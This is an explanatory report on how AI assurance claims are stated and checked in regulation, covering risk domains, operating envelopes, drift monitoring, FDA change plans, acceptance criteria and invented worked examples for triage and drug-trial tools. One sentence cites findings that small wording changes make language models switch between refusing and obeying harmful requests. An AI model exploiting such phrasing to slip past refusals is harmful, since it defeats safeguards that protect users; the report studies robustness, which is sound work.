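A sponsor that answers "not assessed" should explain why and state any precautions users should take in the meantime. If regulators reject every submission that contains this answer, sponsors will write "not applicable" instead or run a token test, but sponsors have little reason to test anything difficult if regulators always accept it. Regulators can have every sponsor answer the same list and decide which gaps to tolerate based on the risk level of the use. For example, they could require the sponsor to assess certain domains before approving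 a high-risk use, and let the sponsor leave those domains unassessed for a low-risk one.

Here is a short version for an invented hospital triage tool. It reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs in the emergency department and suggests an urgency rating from 1 to 5. The nurse makes the final decision.

| Domain | Answer | Pathway and people affected | Measure and result | Remaining risk |
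|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient injury | Assessed | The tool rates a critically ill patient as non-urgent, the nurse agrees, and treatment comes late | Records of 300 patients who needed intensive care; the tool underrated 3 | A miss rate of up to about 2.6%, before any correction by nurses |
| Unequal performance | Assessed | Notes taken through an interpreter omit symptoms, so patients who need one wait too long | 24 of the same 300 patients had an interpreter; no misses | A miss rate of up to about 12% in this group |
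| Privacy loss | Assessed | Staff from other departments read patients' stored notes | One month of access logs; two improper views, and the hospital has since closed that route | Staff with valid access can still misuse it |
| Tampering | Not assessed | An intruder changes vital signs, and patients get the wrong rating | None yet; an outside team will test this in March | Unknown; until then, nurses compare the readings with the bedside monitor |
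| Help with weapons | Not applicable | None | Reason: the tool can output only a number from 1 to 5 | None |
| Crowding (added by the sponsor) | Assessed | The tool rates too many patients as urgent, and the sickest wait behind them | Replay of 30 days of arrivals; the median wait for the sickest rose from 6 to 8 minutes | Longer delays on busier days |

If the sponsor had been free to choose its domains, it could have reported only that its tool caught 99% of critically ill patients. That would have been true, but it would have concealed that security was untested and that there was little evidence on patients with interpreters.

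The upper limits in the last column use 95% confidence, as in the melanoma example. A competitor with 6 misses among 300 patients could claim a miss rate of at most about 4%, a third of this sponsor's limit, even though this sponsor had no misses among its 24 patients.

### Why an average score misleads

Hospitals and ministers will want a single number, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the triage tool's sponsor eventually tests all five domains and scores each out of 100. The tool scores 98, 97, 96 and 99 in four domains but 40 for tampering, because the outside team found an easy way to change patients' ratings. Its average is 86. A rival that scores 85 in every domain ranks lower, although it has no serious weakness.

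A sponsor can also raise its average by adding easy domains. If the first sponsor adds a sixth domain and scores 100 in it, its average rises to 88 while the software stays the same. A fixed list of domains prevents this, but good results in one domain still offset bad results in another. A patient whose rating an intruder has changed gains nothing from the tool's excellent privacy. Giving tampering a larger weight would help in this case, but somebody would have to choose the weight, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell how much that choice affected it.

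NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also recognises that organisations have to make trade-offs, for example when a privacy technique makes a system less accurate, and wants them to do so openly and justify the result. Separate results let a reader see these trade-offs. The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to show that each identified risk is acceptable, so a low biological risk can't offset a high cyber risk.

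Reporting only the lowest score avoids the averaging problem but assumes that a score of 40 is equally bad on a security test and a fairness test. It is better to set an acceptance criterion for each domain and report whether the system met it.

A system may pass in every domain and still pose too much risk overall. If each of ten domains carries an independent 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. Unlike an average, this combined chance rises with every risk the sponsor adds. The Code therefore requires signatories to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one.

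### Objections to a common list

A fixed list can miss harms that were unknown when it was written, and sponsors who have answered every question may stop looking for others. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. California's law also provides for an annual review, but the review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

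An open list adapts faster but makes comparison harder. Two careful companies could follow the Code's open search and identify different risks, with only one including harm to public mental health. A regulator might then penalise the more thorough company for listing more problems. The crowding row in the triage example creates the same problem, since a competitor that never considered crowding would appear to have a cleaner record. The regulator can avoid this by asking the competitor about crowding before comparing the two.

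Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A sponsor can write "not applicable" in one sentence, or run an undemanding test so that it can write "assessed". Checkable reasons and full results make such answers easier to catch, but only if officials read them, and a long list of risks leaves less time for each answer. A regulator could keep the list short for each class of use and check a random sample of the "not applicable" answers. Even then, it may be unable to confirm some answers, especially a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

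Honest answers can also hurt the sponsor if they are made public. A statement that nobody has tested the triage tool for tampering would help an attacker, and a patient's lawyer might quote it after an accident. The sponsor could give the regulator the full table and publish a version with marked redactions, as SB 53 allows. Under the Code, the AI Office likewise receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while companies publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

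A fixed list of risk domains, with a version number and room for additions, would probably work best. When several sponsors add the same domain, as might happen with crowding, the regulator can include it in the next version and require all sponsors to respond to it. Claims made under different versions can still be compared on the domains that those versions share.

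## How is an operating envelope described, tested and kept current?

The sponsor of the hospital triage tool found that it underrated 3 of 300 critically ill patients. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool also needs to know if it will do as well with children, with incomplete notes, or on a night with twice the usual arrivals. The operating envelope should answer this, because it describes the conditions under which the sponsor's result holds. The context of use only describes what the tool is for.

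The operating envelope and the context of use can change independently. If the hospital buys new patient monitors, the tool does the same job but may be operating outside its envelope. If the hospital lets the tool send people to the waiting room without a nurse's decision, the inputs stay the same, but the context of use changes and a mistake is more dangerous.

The operating envelope of a tool like this has at least seven dimensions. AI agents add another, the permissions they hold in other software. Along each dimension, the sponsor can mark which conditions are tested, assumed or excluded. Tested conditions are those for which the sponsor has results. Assumed conditions are those for which it has no results but has a reason to expect the claim to hold. Excluded conditions are those for which it makes no claim and in which staff should work without the tool. The entries below are invented.

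| Dimension | Tested | Assumed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults up to 90 | Adults over 90 | Children |
| Input quality | Complete notes and all five vital signs | One vital sign missing | Two or more missing |
| Site | Two city hospitals | Other emergency departments in the same network | Ambulances |
| User skill | Nurses with a year of triage experience | Newly trained triage nurses | Reception staff |
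| Workload | Up to 20 arrivals an hour | 21 to 30 | More than 30 |
| Connected software | Records system, release 8 | Release 8 with security patches | Any other records system |
| Version | Release 2.4 of the tool | None | Every other release |

A regulator should read the "assumed" column most closely. For example, busy nurses write shorter notes, so a heavy workload can lower the quality of the inputs, even though the sponsor might correctly argue that a busy hour doesn't change how the software works.

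A sponsor can also test every condition separately and still miss combinations of them. For example, its test cases may include 85-year-olds and busy hours, but no 85-year-old who arrived in a busy hour. Three conditions in each of seven dimensions give 2,187 combinations. Sponsors will not test all of them, but they can report which ones their test cases included.

### The precedent from automated driving

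Vehicle engineers have the most developed version of this idea, which they call the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is supposed to work. SAE J3016, a widely used engineering standard, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Level 4 system might drive only in one area or in certain weather, while a Level 5 system can drive in any on-road conditions that a human driver could manage. A glossary entry for the term gives the example of a feature that drives only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather.

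In ISO 34503, a voluntary standard mainly for Levels 3 and 4, ISO (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups:

- scenery, which includes the type of road, its geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, as well as junctions and temporary structures
- environmental conditions, which include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself

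The standard calls for objective boundaries so that different readers will agree on where they are. One way to set such boundaries is to write each condition as an attribute, a comparison and a value. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses statements such as "road type = motorway" and "speed limit < 60 km/h", which a person or a program can check much more easily than a vague condition such as "suitable roads".

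A definition also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. Felske and colleagues describe two options in ASAM OpenODD, an industry format for these definitions. Restrictive mode excludes anything the developer leaves out, and permissive mode includes it. If a definition covers rain but never mentions snow, the car may drive in snow only under permissive mode. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) implements only the restrictive mode for now. That is the better default for assurance claims, because a sponsor that forgets a condition then claims less instead of more.

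ISO separates the design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. The target domain is often larger. ISO accepts that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle meets, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its design domain, usually a minimal risk manoeuvre such as pulling over and stopping. Testers should also try scenarios at the boundary of the design domain and outside it, partly to check that nobody can misuse the system there. For the triage tool, an equivalent test would be to enter a six-year-old's record and check that the tool gives no rating.

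ISO 34503 does not cover how to test each attribute or how a vehicle should monitor it. Two manufacturers can therefore describe fog in the same terms even if only one of their cars can recognise it.

Driving standards also focus on the surroundings, but the triage tool's results also depend on the nurse. Shipping is a closer model in this respect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes Rødseth et al.'s "operational envelope" for autonomous ships, which adds the abilities of human operators and the available fallbacks.

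### Inputs that nobody can list

Unlike rain and speed limits, much of what matters in a nurse's note is not measurable. A program can check the note's language and length, but not whether the nurse left out a symptom. Small differences in wording can also matter. *Bounding the Black Box* cites work by Stanovsky et al. in which minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

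Restrictive and permissive definitions also both fail for triage notes. Nearly every note contains a sentence that no sponsor has listed, so a restrictive envelope would exclude almost all of them. A permissive one would admit any text, including poetry or a pasted lab report. A sponsor can instead define part of the envelope by where the inputs come from, for example "notes that triage nurses at these two hospitals wrote in 2026". The sponsor can then test a random sample of those notes without describing every feature they might have. However, this makes it harder to tell whether a new hospital's notes belong to the same population.

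A fallback is also harder to arrange for the triage tool than for a self-driving car, which can stop at the roadside. A patient with chest pain still needs a rating, and the only fallback is a nurse who works without the tool. The hospital therefore has to keep enough nurses who can do so, including on busy nights when many cases fall outside the envelope at once.

### A certificate for a limited domain

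*Bounding the Black Box*, a research proposal from April 2026, outlines a way to turn an envelope into a pass-or-fail test. In the first stage, a public authority fixes two values. Delta (δ) is the highest acceptable probability of failure. Epsilon (ε) is the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera or a change in phrasing. The paper compares δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. Engineers can test whether a system meets δ but can't derive the right value from the system.

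The second stage uses two existing statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA. For a braking system that should recognise pedestrians, it works like this:

1. The tester draws a random sample of pedestrian images and keeps those the model classifies correctly.
2. For each image, the tester makes many randomly altered copies within ε.
3. The model scores every copy, and the tester records the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.
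4. If those scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the tester uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the model fail.
5. The tester averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than δ.

Step 4 allows the tester to estimate failures too rare to appear among the copies, provided the curve is accurate at its extreme end.

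The paper calls the method "black-box" because it doesn't need access to the model's weights or design. But it does need the model's scores for the wrong answers as well as the right one, so an outside tester who sees only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" could not run it.

The certificate also covers less than its name suggests, because step 1 discards images that the model already gets wrong. If a model misreads 5% of undisturbed images and disturbances cause errors on 1% of the rest, it fails on about 6% of images in total, but the certificate would cover only the 1%.

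The paper reports no new experiment. It uses a braking example to explain the procedure but gives no measured failure rate, and its accuracy figures come from earlier tests of RoMA. In a test on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test on typing errors in text given to language models, the scores often failed the normality test, which removes the formal guarantee. RoMA's estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

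An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for many purposes, but the braking example borrows its δ from aviation: one failure in a billion operating hours. The error is more than a million times that figure. The sampling margin in step 5 is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of images must be at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the model handles every image perfectly. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. (The example also compares an hourly failure rate with a probability per image, without converting one into the other.) A δ of 1% would need at least 23,026 images, which is feasible. The paper acknowledges that the inequality is conservative and may keep safe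 systems from passing.

To combine several kinds of disturbance, the paper weights each failure probability by how often the disturbance occurs. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 images with glare, 1 in 200 with a scratched lens, and 1 in 100,000 because of sensor noise. If glare affects 2% of driving, a scratched lens affects 1%, and sensor noise is always present, the total is 8 failures per 100,000 images. In a sunnier region where glare affects 20% of driving, the same model would fail 26 times per 100,000. A sponsor therefore needs evidence for its estimates of how often each disturbance occurs, as well as for its test results.

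The certificate applies only up to ε because the test includes no larger disturbances. For example, if light fog is the thickest fog tested, two models that perform identically in it would receive the same certificate, even if only one could detect pedestrians in dense fog. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because RoMA treats disturbances as random.

A regulator could adopt the first stage of this proposal without the second. The regulator would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions, and sponsors could support their claims with RoMA, a plain sample of real cases or some other method. This would be closer to a non-prescriptive requirement, although the regulator would still have to choose δ.

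### Detecting exits and drift

After release, the sponsor needs to know when the system is being used outside its envelope. Software can enforce simple limits by checking a patient's age or the model of a monitor. For limits that are hard to write down, a statistical detector can flag inputs that look unlike the test data, but it will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 weekly patients fall outside the envelope, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the others. It will catch 45, miss 5 and raise 38 false alarms. Nearly half its warnings will be wrong, and nurses may start to ignore them.

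A system can also leave its envelope gradually, through drift. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation uses "data drift" to mean a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Drift can happen even if the software doesn't change. If the maker of Drug B buys vials from a new glass supplier, the new vials may reflect more light, and the camera system may misread their fill levels.

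Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, review where drift comes from in heart medicine. CT software depends on the scanner's manufacturer and how it reconstructs images, ECG software on the recorder's sampling rate and filters, and ultrasound software on the operator's technique. They recommend an acceptance test at each new site, followed by monitoring in which each warning level triggers an action chosen in advance. (They offer their templates as concepts and have not validated them.)

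They also warn against monitoring a single performance measure. A model may still rank patients correctly by risk after its probabilities have become wrong. If it predicts 100 heart problems in a group where only 50 occur, doctors who treat everyone above a fixed risk level will treat too many people.

Monitoring outcomes takes time because someone has to find out what the right answer was. Changes in the inputs show up sooner. A sponsor can count missing vital signs every day, but may wait weeks to learn which patients needed intensive care.

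In its draft, FDA asks for more monitoring where model risk is higher. Sponsors should plan which performance measures to track, how often to track them, and what result will trigger a retest. The detailed plan stays in the manufacturing site's quality system, and the marketing application contains a summary. Many drug submissions need little monitoring because they rely on data that a fixed model produced once. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that a separate 2025 FDA draft for medical devices covers plans to detect drift after release.

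### Changes the regulator approves in advance

Correcting drift usually means changing the software, so the version named in the original claim is no longer the one in use. In the US, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A law from December 2022 created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

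FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan for an AI device should have three parts: a description of each planned change; a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, testing it against preset acceptance criteria and releasing the update; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The current edition (2025) keeps these parts. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from it will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize.

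One of the FDA's invented examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for healthcare providers. Its plan allows new phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs well enough on them.

| Change | What it affects | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Two more smartphones that meet the specification | The envelope, as planned | No |
| Images from a heat-sensing camera | The envelope, outside the plan | Yes |
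| A version that patients use themselves | The context of use | Yes |

The manufacturer must also carry out the test it promised. In another example, the maker of ventilator-setting software retrains its model for a patient group named in the plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the one planned. It needs a new submission, even though the FDA had approved the change itself.

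These plans suit a non-prescriptive approach because the manufacturer proposes its own changes, tests and criteria. However, the baseline needs to be chosen carefully. If each update may be up to two percentage points worse than the last, performance could fall by ten points over five updates without breaking the rule. The FDA's example of a patient monitor avoids this by comparing every update with the original device. An actual update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, used both baselines. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, while for subgroups the developers checked that it was not inferior to the previous version. Repeated updates under the subgroup rule could worsen performance for some patients while overall accuracy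 still met its targets.

Plans can also allow different hospitals to run differently adapted models. "Release 3.1" may then refer to several systems, so a claim about it needs to specify the site. Device makers have been slow to use the plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one.

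A manufacturer can plan only the changes it controls. If its product runs on another company's language model, that company may alter the model on its own schedule. An FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, published in August 2026, raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not policy, and its comment period closed in October.

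### How much real use falls inside?

A sponsor can improve its reported results without improving the software by shrinking the envelope. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 critically ill patients arrive at a hospital with complete notes and vital signs. The triage tool underrates how ill 7 of them are, and does the same for 24 of the other 300. The miss rate is 3.1% if the envelope covers everyone, but 1% if it covers only patients with complete records.

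*Bounding the Black Box* allows the same effect. When the scores don't follow a normal curve, a tester may narrow ε until they do, as long as the certificate flags the uncertified regions. The envelope then depends partly on where the scores follow that curve, and it may leave out the conditions that hospitals or drivers most need it to cover.

The record should state what share of expected real use falls inside the envelope. This figure is based on ISO's distinction between the design domain and the target domain. A sponsor can estimate it by applying the envelope's limits to a year of past records from the sites where it plans to sell. The share can be lower than the separate limits suggest. If each of the seven dimensions excludes 5% of cases, and the exclusions are unrelated, the envelope covers about 70% of use.

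Sponsors also have to calculate the share over the cases the claim is about. The triage tool's envelope might include 90% of all emergency patients but only 70% of the critically ill, who more often arrive unconscious or without records. The claim is about missed critical illness, so the relevant figure is 70%.

A narrow envelope can be safer than a wide one. If nurses working alone would underrate 15 of the 300 patients with incomplete records, a hospital will have 22 misses in total if it doesn't use the tool for those patients, and 31 if it uses the tool for everyone. A regulator that rewarded wide envelopes would push sponsors to claim conditions in which their systems do harm. Regulators should instead ask sponsors to report the share, what happens to everyone else, and whether the software blocks use outside the envelope or the manual only advises against it.

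Sponsors could still inflate the share by redefining expected use. If they define the context of use as "patients with complete records", the envelope covers 100% of it. The regulator can prevent this by setting the denominator itself, for example as every patient who comes to the emergency department. It can also require the sponsor to report the actual share after release. A drop from 70% to 55% would show that the hospital's patients or equipment had changed, possibly months before the miss rate showed it.

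## What evidence lets someone else test the claim?

A sponsor can describe the use, the risks and the operating envelope without running any tests, so an outsider who wants to check the claim also needs the evidence record. These documents show how the sponsor tested the claim and let another party repeat or challenge the test. In the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation, sponsors build most of this record in the last four of its seven steps, from the test plan to the final judgement.

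### From plan to decision in the FDA's draft

Step 4 produces a "credibility assessment plan", which restates the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, then describes the model, the data behind it and the tests. The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with it before carrying it out. It accepts an outline at first and expects the details after it has commented.

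The FDA separates three kinds of data. Developers use training data to set the model's internal values, tuning data to choose among a few trained versions, and test data to measure how well the finished model works. Test data should be independent of the other two, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. Some developers call tuning data "validation data", a usage the FDA avoids. In M15, the international guideline on drug modelling, "validation" means comparing a model with data and existing knowledge. A sponsor who writes "we validated the model on 5,000 cases" may therefore be describing either a test of the finished model or earlier tuning.

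The FDA asks for the details of the test listed below, as far as they apply and in proportion to the model's risk. The last column gives invented entries for the FDA's Drug A example, in which the sponsor wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after dosing.

| Subject | What the sponsor should describe | Invented entry for Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | How it collected, processed, labelled, stored and used them | Records of 900 participants in a 2024 trial, all of whom stayed in hospital |
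| Independence | How it kept them apart from training and tuning data, with a reason for any overlap | Different hospitals and no shared participants |
| Reference method | How it established the right answers, and how well that method performs | Two doctors read each chart and agreed on 97% |
| Relevance to the use | Whether the test cases resemble those the model will meet | Same dose, but few participants over 70 |
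| Evaluation method | Why it suits the model and the use | Compares each label with what happened after dosing |
| Metrics | The measures it chose, with a confidence interval for each estimate | Reactions among participants labelled low-risk; share of participants labelled low-risk |
| Uncertainty | How it estimated confidence in the model's outputs | Repeat blood samples from 100 participants; 3 labels changed |
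| Limitations | Known weaknesses and possible biases | No data on participants with liver disease |
| Code | How it checked the calculations and fixed errors | A second programmer recalculated every result |

The two metrics for Drug A need to be read together, because a model could avoid missing reactions by labelling almost nobody low-risk. The reference method also matters, because nobody can count the errors it fails to detect. If the sponsor's method for diagnosing the reaction detects only 80% of cases, a model that misses ten reactions will appear to have missed eight.

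It is hard for a sponsor to show that its test data are independent of the training data when it builds on another company's model. The FDA asks which data went into any pre-trained model, but the vendor may not disclose them. The sponsor then can't rule out that the model was trained on its test cases, unless it collects new cases after the vendor has finished the model.

In step 5 the sponsor runs the tests, and in step 6 it writes a "credibility assessment report" with the results and any deviations from the plan. The report may go to the FDA as part of a submission or stay with the sponsor until an inspector asks for it. For AI that processes side-effect reports after a drug is on sale, sponsors generally keep such documents, so officials would have to collect them before comparing companies.

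Either the sponsor or the FDA may conclude in step 7 that the evidence is too weak for the model's risk. The FDA lists five ways to proceed, here with possible versions for Drug A:

1. Add other evidence, such as a doctor's assessment, so that the decision rests less on the model.
2. Test the model more rigorously, or develop it further with additional data.
3. Add controls that reduce the risk, such as a wearable monitor for everyone who goes home.
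4. Change the modelling approach.
5. Reject the model for this use or revise the context of use, for example by letting the model decide only who gets the closest monitoring in hospital.

Once developers have seen which participants the model got wrong and responded by developing it further or trying a new modelling approach, those participants no longer provide an independent test. The sponsor needs new participants, and for a rare reaction, finding them could require another trial.

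A sponsor could also make a weak model pass by relaxing the standard it had set. The FDA doesn't list this option. The report on deviations would show the change, but only if the plan had included a standard.

### Setting the acceptance criterion before the test

An acceptance criterion is the result, set before testing, that a system must achieve to support the claim. Although the FDA wants stricter criteria for high-risk models, its list of what a plan should contain doesn't include acceptance criteria. Its two hypothetical examples end at step 3, so they don't include any either.

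Smith and colleagues carry their example of smaller clinical trials through to step 7. They imagine an Alzheimer's trial with 1,000 participants and 90% power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The drug has to succeed on both CDR-SB, a scale that covers cognition and daily function, and ADAS-Cog 14, which mainly covers cognition. In an earlier trial with 453 participants, the AI model's predictions reduced the variance of the 18-month results by 15.9% on CDR-SB and 4.5% on ADAS-Cog 14. Smith and colleagues conclude that the sponsor could enrol 900 people, because power would stay above 86% even if the predictions proved useless.

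A reader can check that figure with the standard formula, which gives 86.8%. But while a 10% cut in participants is well below the measured benefit on the first scale, it is more than twice the benefit on the second. If the second scale's result holds, the trial needs 955 participants, and 900 would give about 88% power on that scale. That loss of power may be acceptable, but Smith and colleagues name no power level at which they would have rejected the cut, and they thought of this use only after the model was complete. They also report their test results without the confidence intervals that the FDA requests.

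PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicine factories from an international association of inspectorates, is stricter about the order of steps. An expert in the manufacturing process defines the criteria, and the company approves them before acceptance testing starts. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure the old process first. If the human inspectors of Drug B catch 96% of badly filled vials, a camera system that catches 95% would fail.

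The same text is a proposed annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines, and the European Commission sought comments on it in 2025. The annex would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing tasks. GMP Publishing's trade-press notice, *Annex 22*, reports that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing that exclusion in 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called the annex a draft in mid-November.

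The rule about matching the old process would be hard to apply to Drug A. The old process keeps everyone in hospital, so nobody has the reaction at home, and a sponsor using a model to send people home could not promise the same. The sponsor would have to propose a limit above zero for reactions at home and justify it by the benefits of going home early.

PIC/S would also have companies protect their test data. Developers should have no access to the data, and a log should show who opened or changed them. The company records which data it used for testing, when and how many times. The number of times matters because a company that keeps testing new versions on the same vials will eventually find one that happens to suit those vials. If a firm is too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The company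 keeps the test data afterwards, along with the physical vials where relevant. If it misses a criterion, departs from the plan or leaves out some of the test data, it has to investigate and justify that.

M15 recommends an analysis plan that contains the technical criteria. The sponsor attaches the plan to the final report so reviewers can compare the two. However, the EMA's edition defines "pre-define" as documenting something before accessing the data or before performing the analysis, whichever is appropriate. A sponsor that already holds the data could therefore look through them, choose a criterion that is easy to meet, and then run the analysis. It would be safer for the sponsor to give the regulator a dated copy of the plan before anyone opens the test data.

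### Claims, arguments and evidence

A sound test can still fail to support the claim, for example if its participants differ from those in the new trial. In their US defence framework, Kapusta and colleagues have developers write down the reasoning that connects the test to the claim in an assurance case, which works like the safety cases for railways and nuclear sites. For every system, the top-level claim is that within its defined scope it will achieve what its developers intend, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.

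That claim is too broad for a single test, so developers divide it into sub-claims. Before testing, they also decide what types of evidence they need and how reviewers will examine and accept the argument. The invented entries below show how Drug A's sponsor might begin.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument that connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants whom the model sends home have the reaction | Results from an earlier trial | Participants in the new trial resemble those in the earlier one |
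| The software at the trial sites works as it did in the test | The same 50 records produce the same labels on both systems | The 50 records exercise every part of the software |
| Staff will notice if the model gets worse | A plan for weekly checks of lab values and daily calls to participants at home | A decline would show up in these checks before it harmed many people |

Sponsors can easily leave out the last column because the connection seems obvious to them. For example, if the new trial's laboratory measures a liver enzyme by a different method and gets readings 20% higher, the earlier results are still correct but no longer support the first sub-claim, and a reviewer who had only those results would not see the problem.

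After defining the claims, developers assess the system, fix the problems they find, check the fixes and submit the case for review. They repeat this cycle until the responsible people accept the case. Kapusta and colleagues count tests, audits, inspections, surveys and simulations as assessments. They also want developers to reuse existing safety and cybersecurity documents as evidence, which would spare them from running similar tests for several offices. Acceptance lasts only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and poses only acceptable risks.

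The framework is incomplete as a basis for comparison because Kapusta and colleagues set no required level of performance or risk. They consider a system "assured" once its stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. One group might accept a failure rate of 1% while another insists on 0.1%, and both systems would count as assured. A regulator comparing two accepted cases therefore has to examine the sub-claims and the numbers that support them. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework needs more detail before defence programmes can apply it.

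### A worked example with two sponsors

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Companies A and B (unrelated to the makers of the melanoma software and the side-effect sorter) are developing similar drugs that can cause the same life-threatening reaction. Each has a model that picks which trial participants can go home after dosing. Everyone stayed in hospital during the tests, so "sent home" means only that the model picked that person to go home.

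A's model sent 600 participants home, and none had the reaction. B's model sent 2,000 home, and 2 had it, a rate of 0.1%. A has the better record so far, but the regulator needs to know how high the true rates could be.

The formula behind the melanoma sample sizes also works in reverse. With p now the true rate of missed reactions among n people sent home, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of no misses falls to 5%:

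(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 600, the bound is about 0.50%.

The bound is roughly 3/n, which for n = 600 gives 0.5%, almost the same as the exact answer. This approximation works because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(ln 0.05 / n), ln 0.05 is close to −3, and e^(−x) is roughly 1 − x when x is small.

B had two misses, so its bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing zero, one or two misses adds up to 5%:

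(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ + 2,000p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹⁹ + 1,999,000p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁹⁸ = 0.05

At 95% confidence, B's results rule out miss rates above about 0.31%. A has the better observed rate, but its results rule out only miss rates above 0.50%. A would need about 950 participants without a miss to match B.

The FDA requests confidence intervals without naming a level or a method, and these figures depend on both. A's bound would be 0.38% at 90% confidence and 0.76% at 99%. One common textbook formula adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is zero when there are no misses. It would give A an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that a sample of 600 people can rule out any misses in future use.

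If both plans had set an acceptance criterion of 0.5% for the upper bound, both companies would have passed. A would have passed only narrowly, because even a test with no misses needs at least 598 participants to meet that criterion. With a criterion of 0.4%, only B would have passed. A good model is also more likely to fail a small test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have no misses in 600 participants only 55% of the time. In a test with 2,000, it could miss up to four reactions and still meet the 0.5% criterion, so it would pass about 95% of the time.

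B has more evidence, which is a reason to rely on its claim, but that doesn't show its model is safer. A's true miss rate could be zero. If the two models had the same miss rate and there were two misses among the 2,600 participants, both would fall in B's larger group 59% of the time by chance.

It is also unclear whether either model is useful. If 1% of all participants have the reaction, 600 people picked at random would include about six cases, and the chance of none is about 1 in 400. If only 0.2% have it, a random group of 600 would have no cases, matching A's result, 30% of the time. Each company therefore has to report how many reactions occurred among the people its model kept in hospital.

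The two tests also covered different people. Of A's 600 participants, 180 had reduced kidney function, which can slow the removal of a drug from the body. None of B's participants had that condition.

| Participants sent home | A's misses | A's upper bound | B's misses | B's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 0 of 420 | 0.71% | 2 of 2,000 | 0.31% |
| Reduced kidney function | 0 of 180 | 1.65% | Not tested | No claim |
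| Everyone tested | 0 of 600 | 0.50% | 2 of 2,000 | 0.31% |

Where their claims overlap, A's bound is more than double B's. For people with reduced kidney function, A has ruled out only rates above 1.65%, or about one in 60, and B makes no claim. Which company has the stronger evidence therefore depends on whom the next trial will enrol.

A's overall bound of 0.50% also assumes that 30% of those sent home have reduced kidney function. Suppose the model's true miss rate is 1.5% in that group and zero in everyone else. The overall rate is then 0.45%, which A's test did not rule out. In a trial where 60% of those sent home had reduced kidney function, the overall rate would be 0.9%, well above A's bound.

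Now suppose A counted reactions for 24 hours after dosing and B for 72. A may have missed reactions on the second or third day that B would have counted, so comparing 0.71% with 0.31% no longer makes sense.

If B logged the time of each reaction, it can recalculate its result under A's 24-hour definition. If both reactions came after the first 24 hours, B has no misses in 2,000 under that definition, and its bound falls to 0.15%. If both came earlier, the bound stays at 0.31%. A can't convert its result to 72 hours without going back to its participants. If it did and learned of one reaction at hour 40 in somebody with normal kidney function, it would have 1 miss in 420 and a bound of about 1.1%.

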